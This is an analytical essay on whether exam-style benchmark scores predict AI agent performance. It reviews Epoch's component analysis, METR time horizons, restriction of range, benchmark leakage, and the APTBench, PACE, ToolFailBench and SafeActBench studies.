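The first component captured about half of the variation, less than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found with a smaller and more uniform set of tests. All the weights Epoch lists for it are positive, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, the highest, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. TheAgentCompany, OSWorld and OSUniverse, which test office work and computer use, are not among the twelve benchmarks that make up 80% of the total weight. This measure of general capability therefore depends much more on questions and coding than on those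 three tests.

The second component is uncorrelated with the first by construction. It describes how models differ from what their general capability would suggest. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Agents doing office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Agents using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Agents using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Agents building factories in a game | 0.33 |
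| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level math | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

All four positive weights belong to agent tests. Among models with the same general capability, those that are better agents tend to be worse at hard math and at questions about videos. If agent ability were just general capability, there would be no reason for these four tests to group together.

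The five models that score highest on the second component are all Anthropic's Claude models, which explains the "Claudiness" in the paper's title. The five lowest, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI. GPT-5's general capability was high, so its low score here means that its agent scores were lower than its other scores would suggest, not that it is a weak agent.

This is the most direct sign so far of something that question scores miss, but the evidence is fragile. The component was only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with results from random data of the same shape. Many models had not taken many of the tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If mostly Claude models had taken the computer-use tests, the estimates for other models could have exaggerated the pattern or hidden part of it. The component also separates two companies so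 cleanly that it may reflect their training choices more than any general difference between agent work and answering questions.

Epoch offers two explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the data. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it gives better results on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all together because customers want all of them. Early language models looked like the deep case, because training on ordinary web text improved performance on many language tasks at once. AlphaGo looked like the contingent case, because it beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else.

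Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of benchmark scores. In the deep world, though, a rising question score is a reason to expect better performance even on kinds of agent task that nobody trained models for, whereas in the contingent world the two scores rise together only while developers keep working on both. Epoch sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math.

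Epoch suggests giving models an unusual test that they can't have trained on, then checking whether the results follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to keep track of where it has already looked, much as an agent has to track state. Across ten models, the average score on the adapted tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as the deep view would predict. But scores on one of the tests, a set of picture puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten models.

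### The same order at different levels

Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show how well models perform, and percentage scores are a poor guide because they depend on how hard each benchmark is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced a more comparable unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Ord treated this length as a half-life.

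A horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task must also be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour math problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a long exam made up of short questions is a series of short tasks.

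In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons on scientific questions (GPQA), math contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on the computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind the others.

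With a constant delay like this, the two sets of scores can be highly correlated despite a large gap between them. If every new model improves on both kinds of task, the models will rank in the same order on both tests, even though computer use remains two years behind.

In METR's comparison, software tasks had horizons close to GPQA's, even though they are agent tasks that require the model to use tools over many steps. The large gap in 2025 was between computer use and everything else. Inaccurate mouse clicks were one suspected cause, because OSWorld had attributed 75% of failures to them. But the WebArena agents, which worked from the text of each web page, also had short horizons, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

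The exact size of the gap is uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPQA, the time people needed to answer a question became a weaker guide to its difficulty for models as the models improved. The strongest models did almost as well on slow questions as on quick ones, so their time horizons on GPQA mean little.

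Ratios between time horizons can also be misleading. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, a model with a 2-minute horizon may have been much closer to catching up than the 40- to 100-fold gap suggests.

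*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times. A plausible systematic error could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is too small to explain a 40-fold gap, although METR's human times for the other benchmarks were often rougher than those for its own tasks.

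### Where computer use stands in late 2026

Scores on the original kind of computer-use test have risen greatly. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, on which people completed about 72% of tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. These scores are not far below those on GPQA Diamond, so comparing percentages would now suggest that the gap between question and agent scores has almost closed.

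The gap widens again on longer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports partial-credit scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion, and an agent called Simular Sai with 73.0% and 28.25%. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

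Software horizons have kept growing. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours, but the 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to measure it well. METR later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on that set of tasks, and it built harder ones. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's largely software tasks.

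Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, mainly by extending the earlier trend. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too low. The new tasks make an exact comparison impossible, but here too the trend over time predicted agent performance fairly well without any question scores.

A rough calculation suggests how far computer use still lags. If every OSWorld 2.0 task took 1.6 hours, the median for a person, and success fell with task length as METR assumed for OSWorld, Fable 5.1's 41.7% completion rate would imply a horizon of a little over an hour, about 25 times shorter than 27 hours. The gap was 40 to 100 times in 2025, but this calculation is too rough to show that it has narrowed.

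The 27-hour figure also applies only to work with checkable answers. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on those. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

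## Among models of similar strength, a question score says much less

Most companies choosing an agent have a shortlist of recent models with similar question scores. Within that shortlist, the correlation between question scores and agent scores can be far below the roughly 0.8 estimated across all models, even when the tests are the same.

### Restriction of range

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Psychologists encountered it when studying hiring tests. Employers can observe job performance only among the applicants they hire, who mostly scored well on the test. Among those people, the test seems to predict performance poorly.

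R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives a standard formula, which it traces to Thorndike in 1949, for estimating the correlation in a full group from the correlation in a selected part of it. Turned round, the formula gives the correlation to expect in the selected part:

*r* = *Ru* / √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²)

Here *R* is the correlation across all models, *r* is the correlation on the shortlist, and *u* is the standard deviation of question scores on the shortlist divided by their standard deviation across all models.

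Suppose that across all models, question scores and agent scores both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their correlation is 0.80. Each extra point on the question test goes with an average of 0.8 extra points on the agent test, and agent scores scatter around that average trend with a standard deviation of 12 points. Among the shortlisted models, question scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points. They account for 4 points of spread in the agent scores (0.8 × 5), but the scatter is still 12 points. The correlation within the shortlist is therefore 4 / √(4² + 12²), or about 0.32.

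The question score helps less on the shortlist because guessing the average works much better there. Predictions from the question score typically miss by 12 points, both across all models and on the shortlist. Guessing the average typically misses by 20 points across all models, so using the question score cuts the error by 40%. On the shortlist, guessing the average misses by 12.6 points, so using the question score cuts the error by only 5%.

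The last column below shows how often the model with the higher question score would also be the better agent, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Spread of question scores, compared with all models | Correlation | Higher question score picks the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.80 | 80% |
| Half | 0.55 | 69% |
| A quarter | 0.32 | 60% |
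| An eighth | 0.16 | 55% |

Gross and Fleischman's *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* sets out the conditions the formula depends on. The relation between the two scores must be linear with even scatter, and selection must depend on the question score alone.

Language models probably break both conditions. Weak agents all score near zero on a hard agent test, so the scatter is smaller among weak models than among strong ones, which would make 0.32 too high for a shortlist of strong models. But success on long tasks rises steeply once single steps are very accurate. Among strong models, a small gain in question score could therefore come with a large gain in agent score, which would make 0.32 too low.

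Companies may also shortlist models for different reasons, one for its excellent exam results and another because programmers like it as an agent. The correlation on such a shortlist can be negative even though it is positive across all models. The 0.32 figure illustrates how far a correlation can fall, and the figure for a real shortlist could be higher or lower.

### Saturated and leaked question sets

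Restriction of range occurs when models are similar in the ability a question test measures. Saturation is a separate problem, in which models that differ in that ability still get nearly the same score. If two models could both answer almost any question at the level of GPQA Diamond, their scores won't show which could answer much harder ones.

The five models compared earlier on GPQA Diamond and AutomationBench have GPQA scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparisons between the models are more precise than this standard error implies because they all answer the same questions, but much of the remaining spread could still be due to chance. Saturation also makes the relation between the two tests nonlinear, since agent scores can keep rising after question scores have stopped.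 Epoch AI used rank correlations partly for this reason, as they don't assume a linear relation.

Kearns notes that models can get unrealistically high scores by memorizing test questions that appeared in their training data. If every model has memorized the same quarter of a test, a model that would get 60% on fresh questions scores 70%, and one that would get 80% scores 85%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the order stays the same.

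Leaked test questions distort comparisons more when some models have memorized more of them than others. A model that would get 60% on fresh questions but has memorized the answers to half the test scores 80%, the same as a model that gets 80% without memorizing any. Memorized answers don't help an agent find a particular customer's booking, so the two models could perform very differently as agents.

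Leaks can also strengthen the correlation. Models have memorized fixes from SWE-bench too, and if the same models had memorized both tests, their two scores would correlate more strongly than their abilities do.

### Similar MMLU scores, a 30-point difference

In *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, October 2025), six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points.

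The comparison used 12 models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The main question sets were MMLU, GSM8K (school math) and EvalPlus (short programming exercises). The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, and the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The scores came from the developers' reports, which didn't cover every test, so some comparisons included fewer than 12 models.

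The correlations were weak throughout, and most were negative. Adding two more question sets, MATH and the reasoning test BBH, did not change this. Individual models show how the rankings came apart:

- The largest Qwen3 model had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower ones.
- DeepSeek-V3 did poorly on EvalPlus and very well on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench.
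- GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, yet on SWE-bench Verified it was close to DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which had both scored above 92 on GSM8K.

Restriction of range would produce much of this pattern, because most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K but between about 20 and just over 60 on SWE-bench Verified. Qin, Xi and colleagues suggest that complex tasks amplify small differences between models, which is consistent with compounding errors.

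The negative correlations are weak evidence that better question answering makes a model a worse agent. With 12 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.57, which includes the 0.32 in the worked example. The range is wider when some scores are missing. The comparisons also aren't independent, because the same few models appear in all of them, so one unusual model can lower many correlations at once.

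A more serious difficulty is that the question scores in this study came from base models, while the agent scores came from post-trained versions of the same models. A base model is trained on a very large amount of text. It can continue a passage but struggles with complex instructions, so developers train it further, in a step called post-training, to turn it into an assistant or agent.

Some of the 30-point gap could therefore come from post-training, which no test of the base model could detect. If one company trained its model intensively on fixing bugs and another didn't, their SWE-bench scores would differ even if their base models were equally good. The study is directly relevant to developers choosing a base model to build an agent from. A company choosing between finished products would want question scores for those products, and these scores might correlate better with agent scores.

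Agent scores agreed better with one another. GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 were near the top on both bug fixing and customer service, and LongCat-Flash was near the top on customer service and command-line work. Qin, Xi and colleagues read this as a sign of a general agent ability that the question sets miss. Three models are too few to establish that, but four agent tests also grouped together in Epoch's much larger set of scores, which fits the same idea.

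### Turning agent work into exam questions

Base models can't carry out long agent tasks, so testing them as agents isn't an option. APTBench instead turns records of successful agent work into questions that a base model can answer:

1. Collect tasks, such as fixing a bug, along with trajectories in which a person or an agent succeeded.
2. Cut each trajectory off after some number of steps, and show the model the task and everything up to the cut.
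3. Ask what comes next. For a plan, the model chooses from several options. For an action, such as a command, it has to write the exact text.
4. Create the wrong options, either by having a language model spoil the right answer or by taking plans from later in the same trajectory.
5. Have people check the questions.

In one example, an agent has just changed some code. The right plan is to run the script that reproduces the bug and see whether it still fails. The wrong options include fixing a function and checking whether other tests are affected, both of which belong to later steps.

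APTBench has 3,727 questions about software work and 2,255 about researching a topic on the web. Some cover narrower skills, such as finding the faulty lines in a file or deciding which claims a web page supports.

For the fare change, a question might show the log up to the point where the agent has found a seat on tonight's flight. The options could be to tell the customer the price and wait for a yes, charge the first card on file, or announce that the flight has been changed. This question is still multiple-choice, but it is much closer to the job than "May this fare be changed after departure?"

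Qin, Xi and colleagues found that base models' scores on both halves of APTBench correlated strongly and positively with their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The multiple-choice format therefore can't be the main reason MMLU did badly. The content of the questions seems to matter more.

But this comparison left out at least four of the models used in the MMLU comparison, including LongCat-Flash and the largest Qwen3, because their developers had not released the base versions. With so few models, that could change the correlation a lot. Some of the software questions also come from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same collection of bug reports as SWE-bench Verified, so part of the test closely resembles the benchmark it is meant to predict. That doesn't apply to the web-research questions, which also predicted bug fixing well.

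The correlations rose further when Qin, Xi and colleagues left out the questions with very long prompts, possibly because some scores on those questions didn't reflect the models' ability. For example, the larger GLM-4.5 base model scored 0% at writing the next command in a bug fix, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The finished GLM-4.5 is one of the best models in the study at fixing bugs, so the zero probably reflects trouble with the long prompt or the required format. Removing such questions is reasonable, but doing so after seeing the scores could make the test look more predictive than it will be for new models.

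Some of the questions were too hard to separate the models. A model guessing which of four code snippets was faulty would score 25%, and the 14 base models that Qin, Xi and colleagues tested scored between 22% and 34%. Questions that nearly every model gets wrong narrow the spread of scores as much as questions that nearly every model gets right.

APTBench also tests only one answer at a time. Some questions are about fixing an error from a software setup, but the model never has to detect its own mistake or deal with the consequences. APTBench therefore estimates something like *p*, the accuracy per step in the compounding formula, on steps that resemble those of the job. That is more relevant than accuracy on GPQA questions, but it doesn't measure how often an agent repairs its errors.

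*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a model with about 2 billion parameters whose developers used APTBench as intended, to check a base model during training on agent data. They extended the test to math and general tool use, and their model scored close to a Qwen3 model twice its size. A model trained on many agent logs might do well partly because it has had practice on similar text, so developers would still need to check that its post-trained version becomes a better agent.

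### Predicting agent scores from 100 chosen items

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that simple tests can predict agent performance among recent models. It tested 14 models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. It used finished models for both the simple tests and the agent tasks, which avoids the problem with base models in the APTBench study.

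They predicted scores on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with screenshots) and SWT-bench (writing tests that expose a reported bug). All the agents used the same harness. The predictions were based on a pool of about 44,000 items from 19 benchmarks without an agent loop. The pool included MMLU and GPQA as well as tests of planning, short programs, single tool calls and understanding images.

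The method is easiest to follow for one model, such as Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Set Opus 4.6 aside. The next three steps use only the other 13 models.
2. Select items. For each item in the pool, calculate the rank correlation between the 13 models' results on it and their scores on the agent benchmark. Fill one list with the items that have the strongest correlations. Fill another by also favoring items that capture broad differences between models across the whole pool. The two lists together contain 100 items.
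3. Resample the agent scores. An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score depends partly on which tasks it happens to include. Draw tasks at random, with repeats allowed, to produce many slightly different versions of each score. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.
4. Fit a regression, which finds the weights that best turn the 13 models' results on the chosen items into their agent scores. Each list gives its own prediction, and the final prediction is a weighted average of the two.
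5. Run Opus 4.6 on the 100 items, predict its agent score and record the error.

Song and colleagues repeated this for all 14 models, a method called leave-one-out testing. The test matters here because, in a pool of 44,000 items, many will fit the known models by chance and won't help with a new one. Even if no item were related to agent work, about 1% would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more, in either direction, across 13 models. That would be over 400 items, more than enough to fill the lists.

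Their comparison with Lasso, a standard type of regression that drops most items by setting their weights to zero, shows the danger. Lasso fitted the scores of all 14 known models to within 0.5 points on average, but its average error was 5.7 points when predicting the score of a model left out of the fitting.

These are PACE's results for the models it had set aside:

| Agent benchmark | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without bootstrapping | Pairs of models in the right order |
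|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 84% |

The predictions are also cheap. Song and colleagues estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600, while the 100 items cost roughly $1.

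This is consistent with the argument about restriction of range, even though all 14 models are fairly recent and many are close in strength, because PACE selects individual items rather than using total scores on standard tests. An item that every model gets right has no correlation with anything, so PACE never selects it. In effect, the method drops the saturated part of each test and keeps the items that still separate strong models.

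Few of those items are conventional exam questions. Song and colleagues' breakdown by ability implies that MMLU and GPQA together supply at most seven of the 100 items for SWE-bench Verified, at most three for GAIA and none for SWT-bench. PACE is therefore good evidence that short, cheap tests can predict agent scores, but it offers little support for choosing an agent by its MMLU or GPQA score.

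### How good is an error of 3.8 points?

PACE's average error is roughly half that of guessing the average score for every model, judging by the closest comparison available. That comparison is Lasso with its heaviest penalty, which should push nearly all the weights to zero and so predict roughly the average for every model. Its mean error was 7.5 points, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the real scores.

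The improvement is probably smaller on SWE-bench Verified. Of the four benchmarks, this is where PACE has both its lowest mean error and its lowest rank correlation. This suggests that the 14 models had similar scores, which would make small errors easy to achieve and the models hard to rank correctly. The best version of Lasso had an error of 2.8 points on this benchmark, compared with 2.1 for PACE.

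The improvement from 0.39 to 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified with bootstrapping is another reason for caution. Resampling the tasks adds no information about the models, and in an ordinary regression it would leave the weights almost unchanged. The improvement may come from an indirect effect, such as a change in how strongly the method limits large weights. With only 14 models, small changes in the predictions can move several models up or down the ranking, and a rough 95% interval around the 0.67 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

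Predicting the score of one left-out model is also easier than predicting the score of a new one, because 11 of the 14 models share a developer with at least one other model in the set. When Claude Opus 4.6 is left out, for instance, the predictions can still draw on results from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harder test would leave out all of one developer's models together.

The 84% figure for pairs of models is encouraging, but it includes easy pairs with very different agent scores. A company choosing between two close candidates has a harder pair. If their predicted GAIA scores differ by three points and the typical error is nearly six, the prediction is little help.

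All four benchmarks test either answers or code, and none checks changes to customer records or work in desktop programs. Song and colleagues note that the method might not carry over to agents with other harnesses or tools. They have shown that it works for mostly software tasks, where developers have concentrated much of their training.

### Predicting and measuring

Surprisingly, most of the 100 items that PACE chose for SWE-bench Verified are about images, although the benchmark involves reading and changing code entirely in text. Of these items, 34 come from VisualWebBench, which asks about pictures of web pages, and 29 come from VisualPuzzles, which tests reasoning about images. Tests of planning and writing code contribute far fewer.

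Song and colleagues explain that the visual items distinguish between the 14 models, while the coding items don't because most of the models can already handle them. Models that solve picture puzzles also tend to be good at fixing bugs, even though fixing a bug in a Python library doesn't require solving such puzzles.

This is the difference between predicting an ability and measuring it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, treats an ability as a hidden cause of the scores on the tests that measure it. A prediction needs only a correlation, whatever its cause. A model's price might predict its agent score fairly well, but the price doesn't measure how well the model fixes bugs.

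PACE selects items by the size of their correlation with agent performance and ignores the direction, so an item that better agents tend to get wrong is as eligible as one they tend to get right. This is sensible for prediction, but a model could raise its predicted agent score by giving a worse answer to the first kind of item.

PACE's results with few items also suggest that it mostly measures general strength. With only 25 items, its average rank correlation was 0.83, slightly higher than with 100. If its predictions relied on measuring many separate skills, 25 items would probably be too few.

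This matters only when a developer builds a model unlike the old ones. For example, a text-only model could be excellent at fixing bugs and still fail most of the visual items, and PACE would then predict a low score. Some of the 14 models, such as Qwen3 Coder, are text-only, so the visual items may partly separate models that can process images from models that can't. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models with a new design or kind of training, and recommend refitting the method periodically.

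Predictions of agent ability that mostly reflect model size, the problem Kearns identified, would fail in a similar way. On APTBench's software questions, Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, scored 49.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, scored 50.0%. Among models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, scores ranged from 22.7% to 38.8%. Qin, Xi and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to training data.

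The correlation can also break because people use it. Once the 100 items are public, a developer can train a model on them and raise its predicted SWE-bench score without making it any better at fixing bugs. A developer could have the same effect without cheating, by training a model hard on visual puzzles to improve its image understanding. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the items private, replacing them regularly or drawing a new set for each evaluation. Those steps would prevent memorization, but general training on puzzles could still weaken the link.

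Training on agent tasks carries less of this risk. Models can memorize the fixes in SWE-bench, as the audits found, but a model that gets better at fixing bugs it has never seen has gained the ability the benchmark is meant to test. APTBench falls in between, because a model that learns to choose the right next step in unfamiliar logs has learned part of an agent's job, but not how to recover from its own mistakes.

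Proxy benchmarks are still useful when mistakes are easy to correct. A developer with fifty versions of a model in training can't practically run each one through a full agent benchmark, but can use a proxy to pick the five most promising. A company can also use question scores to rule out models that are clearly too weak. For the last few candidates, the scatter in agent scores is larger than the differences the question test can detect, so the company has to test them on the job itself.

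## Experiments that hold knowledge fixed and vary the task

A weak correlation shows that question scores predict agent scores poorly, but not why. A model that answers well but fails a task may have lost track of its earlier steps, acted before checking something, or run in a harness poorly suited to it. Researchers can separate these causes by giving the model the knowledge it needs and changing another part of the task. Few of these experiments isolate a single cause perfectly, but each rules out some explanations.

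### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (−31) and "coach" (88), the correct answers are −31 and then 57.

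The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the list of words supplies the plan. Apart from a small share of answers in the wrong format, errors must therefore come from carrying out the steps, which Sinha and colleagues call execution.

The experiment used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

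A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn could produce that result. To find out whether the models were getting worse, Sinha and colleagues checked whether each new total was correct given the model's own previous total, even if the previous total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. METR's data could not be used to settle this question for real tasks, but here every turn is equally hard, so a change in accuracy is easy to see.

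The models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly fell when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and fell further when they also had to look the numbers up. Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing something else.

Larger models lasted for more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task needed. This fits the suggestion that model size helps explain why question-answering scores and agent scores rise together.

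### When a model sees its own mistakes

Accuracy might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it accumulates the model's own errors. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to a history of the same length lowered accuracy further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because the models are trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a list full of wrong totals is another wrong total.

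Greater model size helped with only one of the two effects. Three very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

Training a model to reason before it answers seems to stop its earlier mistakes from making later answers less accurate. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because they worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

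Simpler remedies helped less. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their steps didn't stop them from getting worse after seeing errors. Telling models to recheck the previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the model needs in this task. Hiding earlier turns wouldn't be safe for an agent changing a flight, which may still need information from the start of the conversation.

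Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models could not manage more than six words. These are the results for four leading models of 2025 with reasoning:

| Model | Longest list | Error rate per word that would give 80% |
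|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. On that assumption, GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, because of an accuracy difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per word. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, that difference would amount to less than half a question.

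The effect of self-conditioning on real agents is less clear. Sinha and colleagues examined failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, and found agents repeating an earlier mistake in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are rough estimates of self-conditioning, since an agent can get stuck in a loop for other reasons. An agent that can run code would also have no trouble with the original task, because a one-line program can add up the numbers.

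### Tool results that contradict memory

Agents usually have to find information with tools instead of reading it in the prompt. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models look things up when they should and whether they use what they find. Its fake tools return values that differ from what a model probably remembers. For example, a finance tool might return an unfamiliar price for a well-known company's shares. If that price appears in the final answer, the model must have got it from the tool.

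The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750, the model needs a tool. The other 250 are controls, in which the same tools are available but the model should answer directly. Each task has one question, one opportunity to use tools and one final answer. A program and two language models each label the result, and the majority label is final.

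Soni's main results cover 19 models. Two of them, both from Meta's older Llama 3.1 family, behaved very differently from the rest:

| Result | The other 17 models | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the tool and used the result properly | 65–86% | 63% | 47% |
| Made no valid call | 12–29% | 24% | 21% |
| Called the tool but ignored the result | 0.7–5.5% | 11% | 30% |
| Called the tool but added invented details | 0.1–2.4% | 2% | 2% |
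| Called a tool on a control task | 0–1.6% | 78% | 98% |

The main problem for the 17 models was failing to call the tool. When they called it, they used the result properly 91% to 99% of the time. Only valid calls count, so some of the missing calls may have been attempts that the software could not read.

Scores on the controls depend on a model's habits as well as its size. Llama-3.1-70B passed only 9% of the controls, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, passed 98%. Most of that gap comes from unnecessary tool calls, which count as failures even if the final answer is right. A conventional question test would not reveal this habit, because it offers no tools to call.

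Models ignored tool results most often in finance, where the median rate among the 17 models was about 12%, compared with under 1% in cybersecurity. These figures are probably too high because they come from the program's labels alone, which sometimes miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Soni suggests that models may have strong associations with particular share prices and market values, which compete with the tool's result.

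Two small models that Soni left out of the main comparison wrote answers that appeared to cite a tool, although the logs contained no valid call. For one of them, the lack of valid calls may have been partly due to the software that reads tool calls.

The deliberate contradictions make the results easy to interpret, but they also make the test unusual. If a drug reference returned a dose far outside the normal range, a careful professional might question it instead of copying it into an answer. The benchmark would count that caution as a failure if the answer left out the tool's value.

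### Judging an action and carrying it out

In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned the same 100 cases from their benchmark, SafeActBench, into both questions and tasks. The benchmark covers six areas of work, including customer service, finance and healthcare. In a typical case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent must confirm that the charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and confirm the amount charged.

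In the question version, the model receives all the evidence and a proposed action, and decides whether the action is allowed. In the task version, the same model in the same harness has to find the evidence, work out the action and carry it out. The grader is stricter than τ-bench's database comparison, because an agent fails if it makes the right refund before completing every required check.

| Model and harness | Judged the action correctly | Completed the task | Gap (points) | Gap in the balanced test (points) |
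|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95% | 52% | 43 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97% | 28% | 69 | −10 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99% | 33% | 66 | 13 |

Every proposed action in the 100 question versions was correct, so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. Lin and colleagues checked for this by giving each of the three combinations 24 invalid proposals, and all three rejected every one.

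They also ran the balanced test in the last column. It has 99 scenarios, split equally among those where the right decision is to allow the action, block it or wait for more evidence. Both versions of the test give the model a proposed action, so it never has to work one out. One version also gives it the evidence, while the other requires the model to find it.

The gap was much smaller in this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in its own developer's harness, lost about 5 points when they had to find the evidence. GLM-5.2 in the Inspect harness did better when it had to search, although 23 of its answers in the question version were in an invalid format. Most of the original gap seems to come from working out and carrying out the action, or from the stricter grading of the whole process. The two tests differ in both, so they can't separate the two causes.

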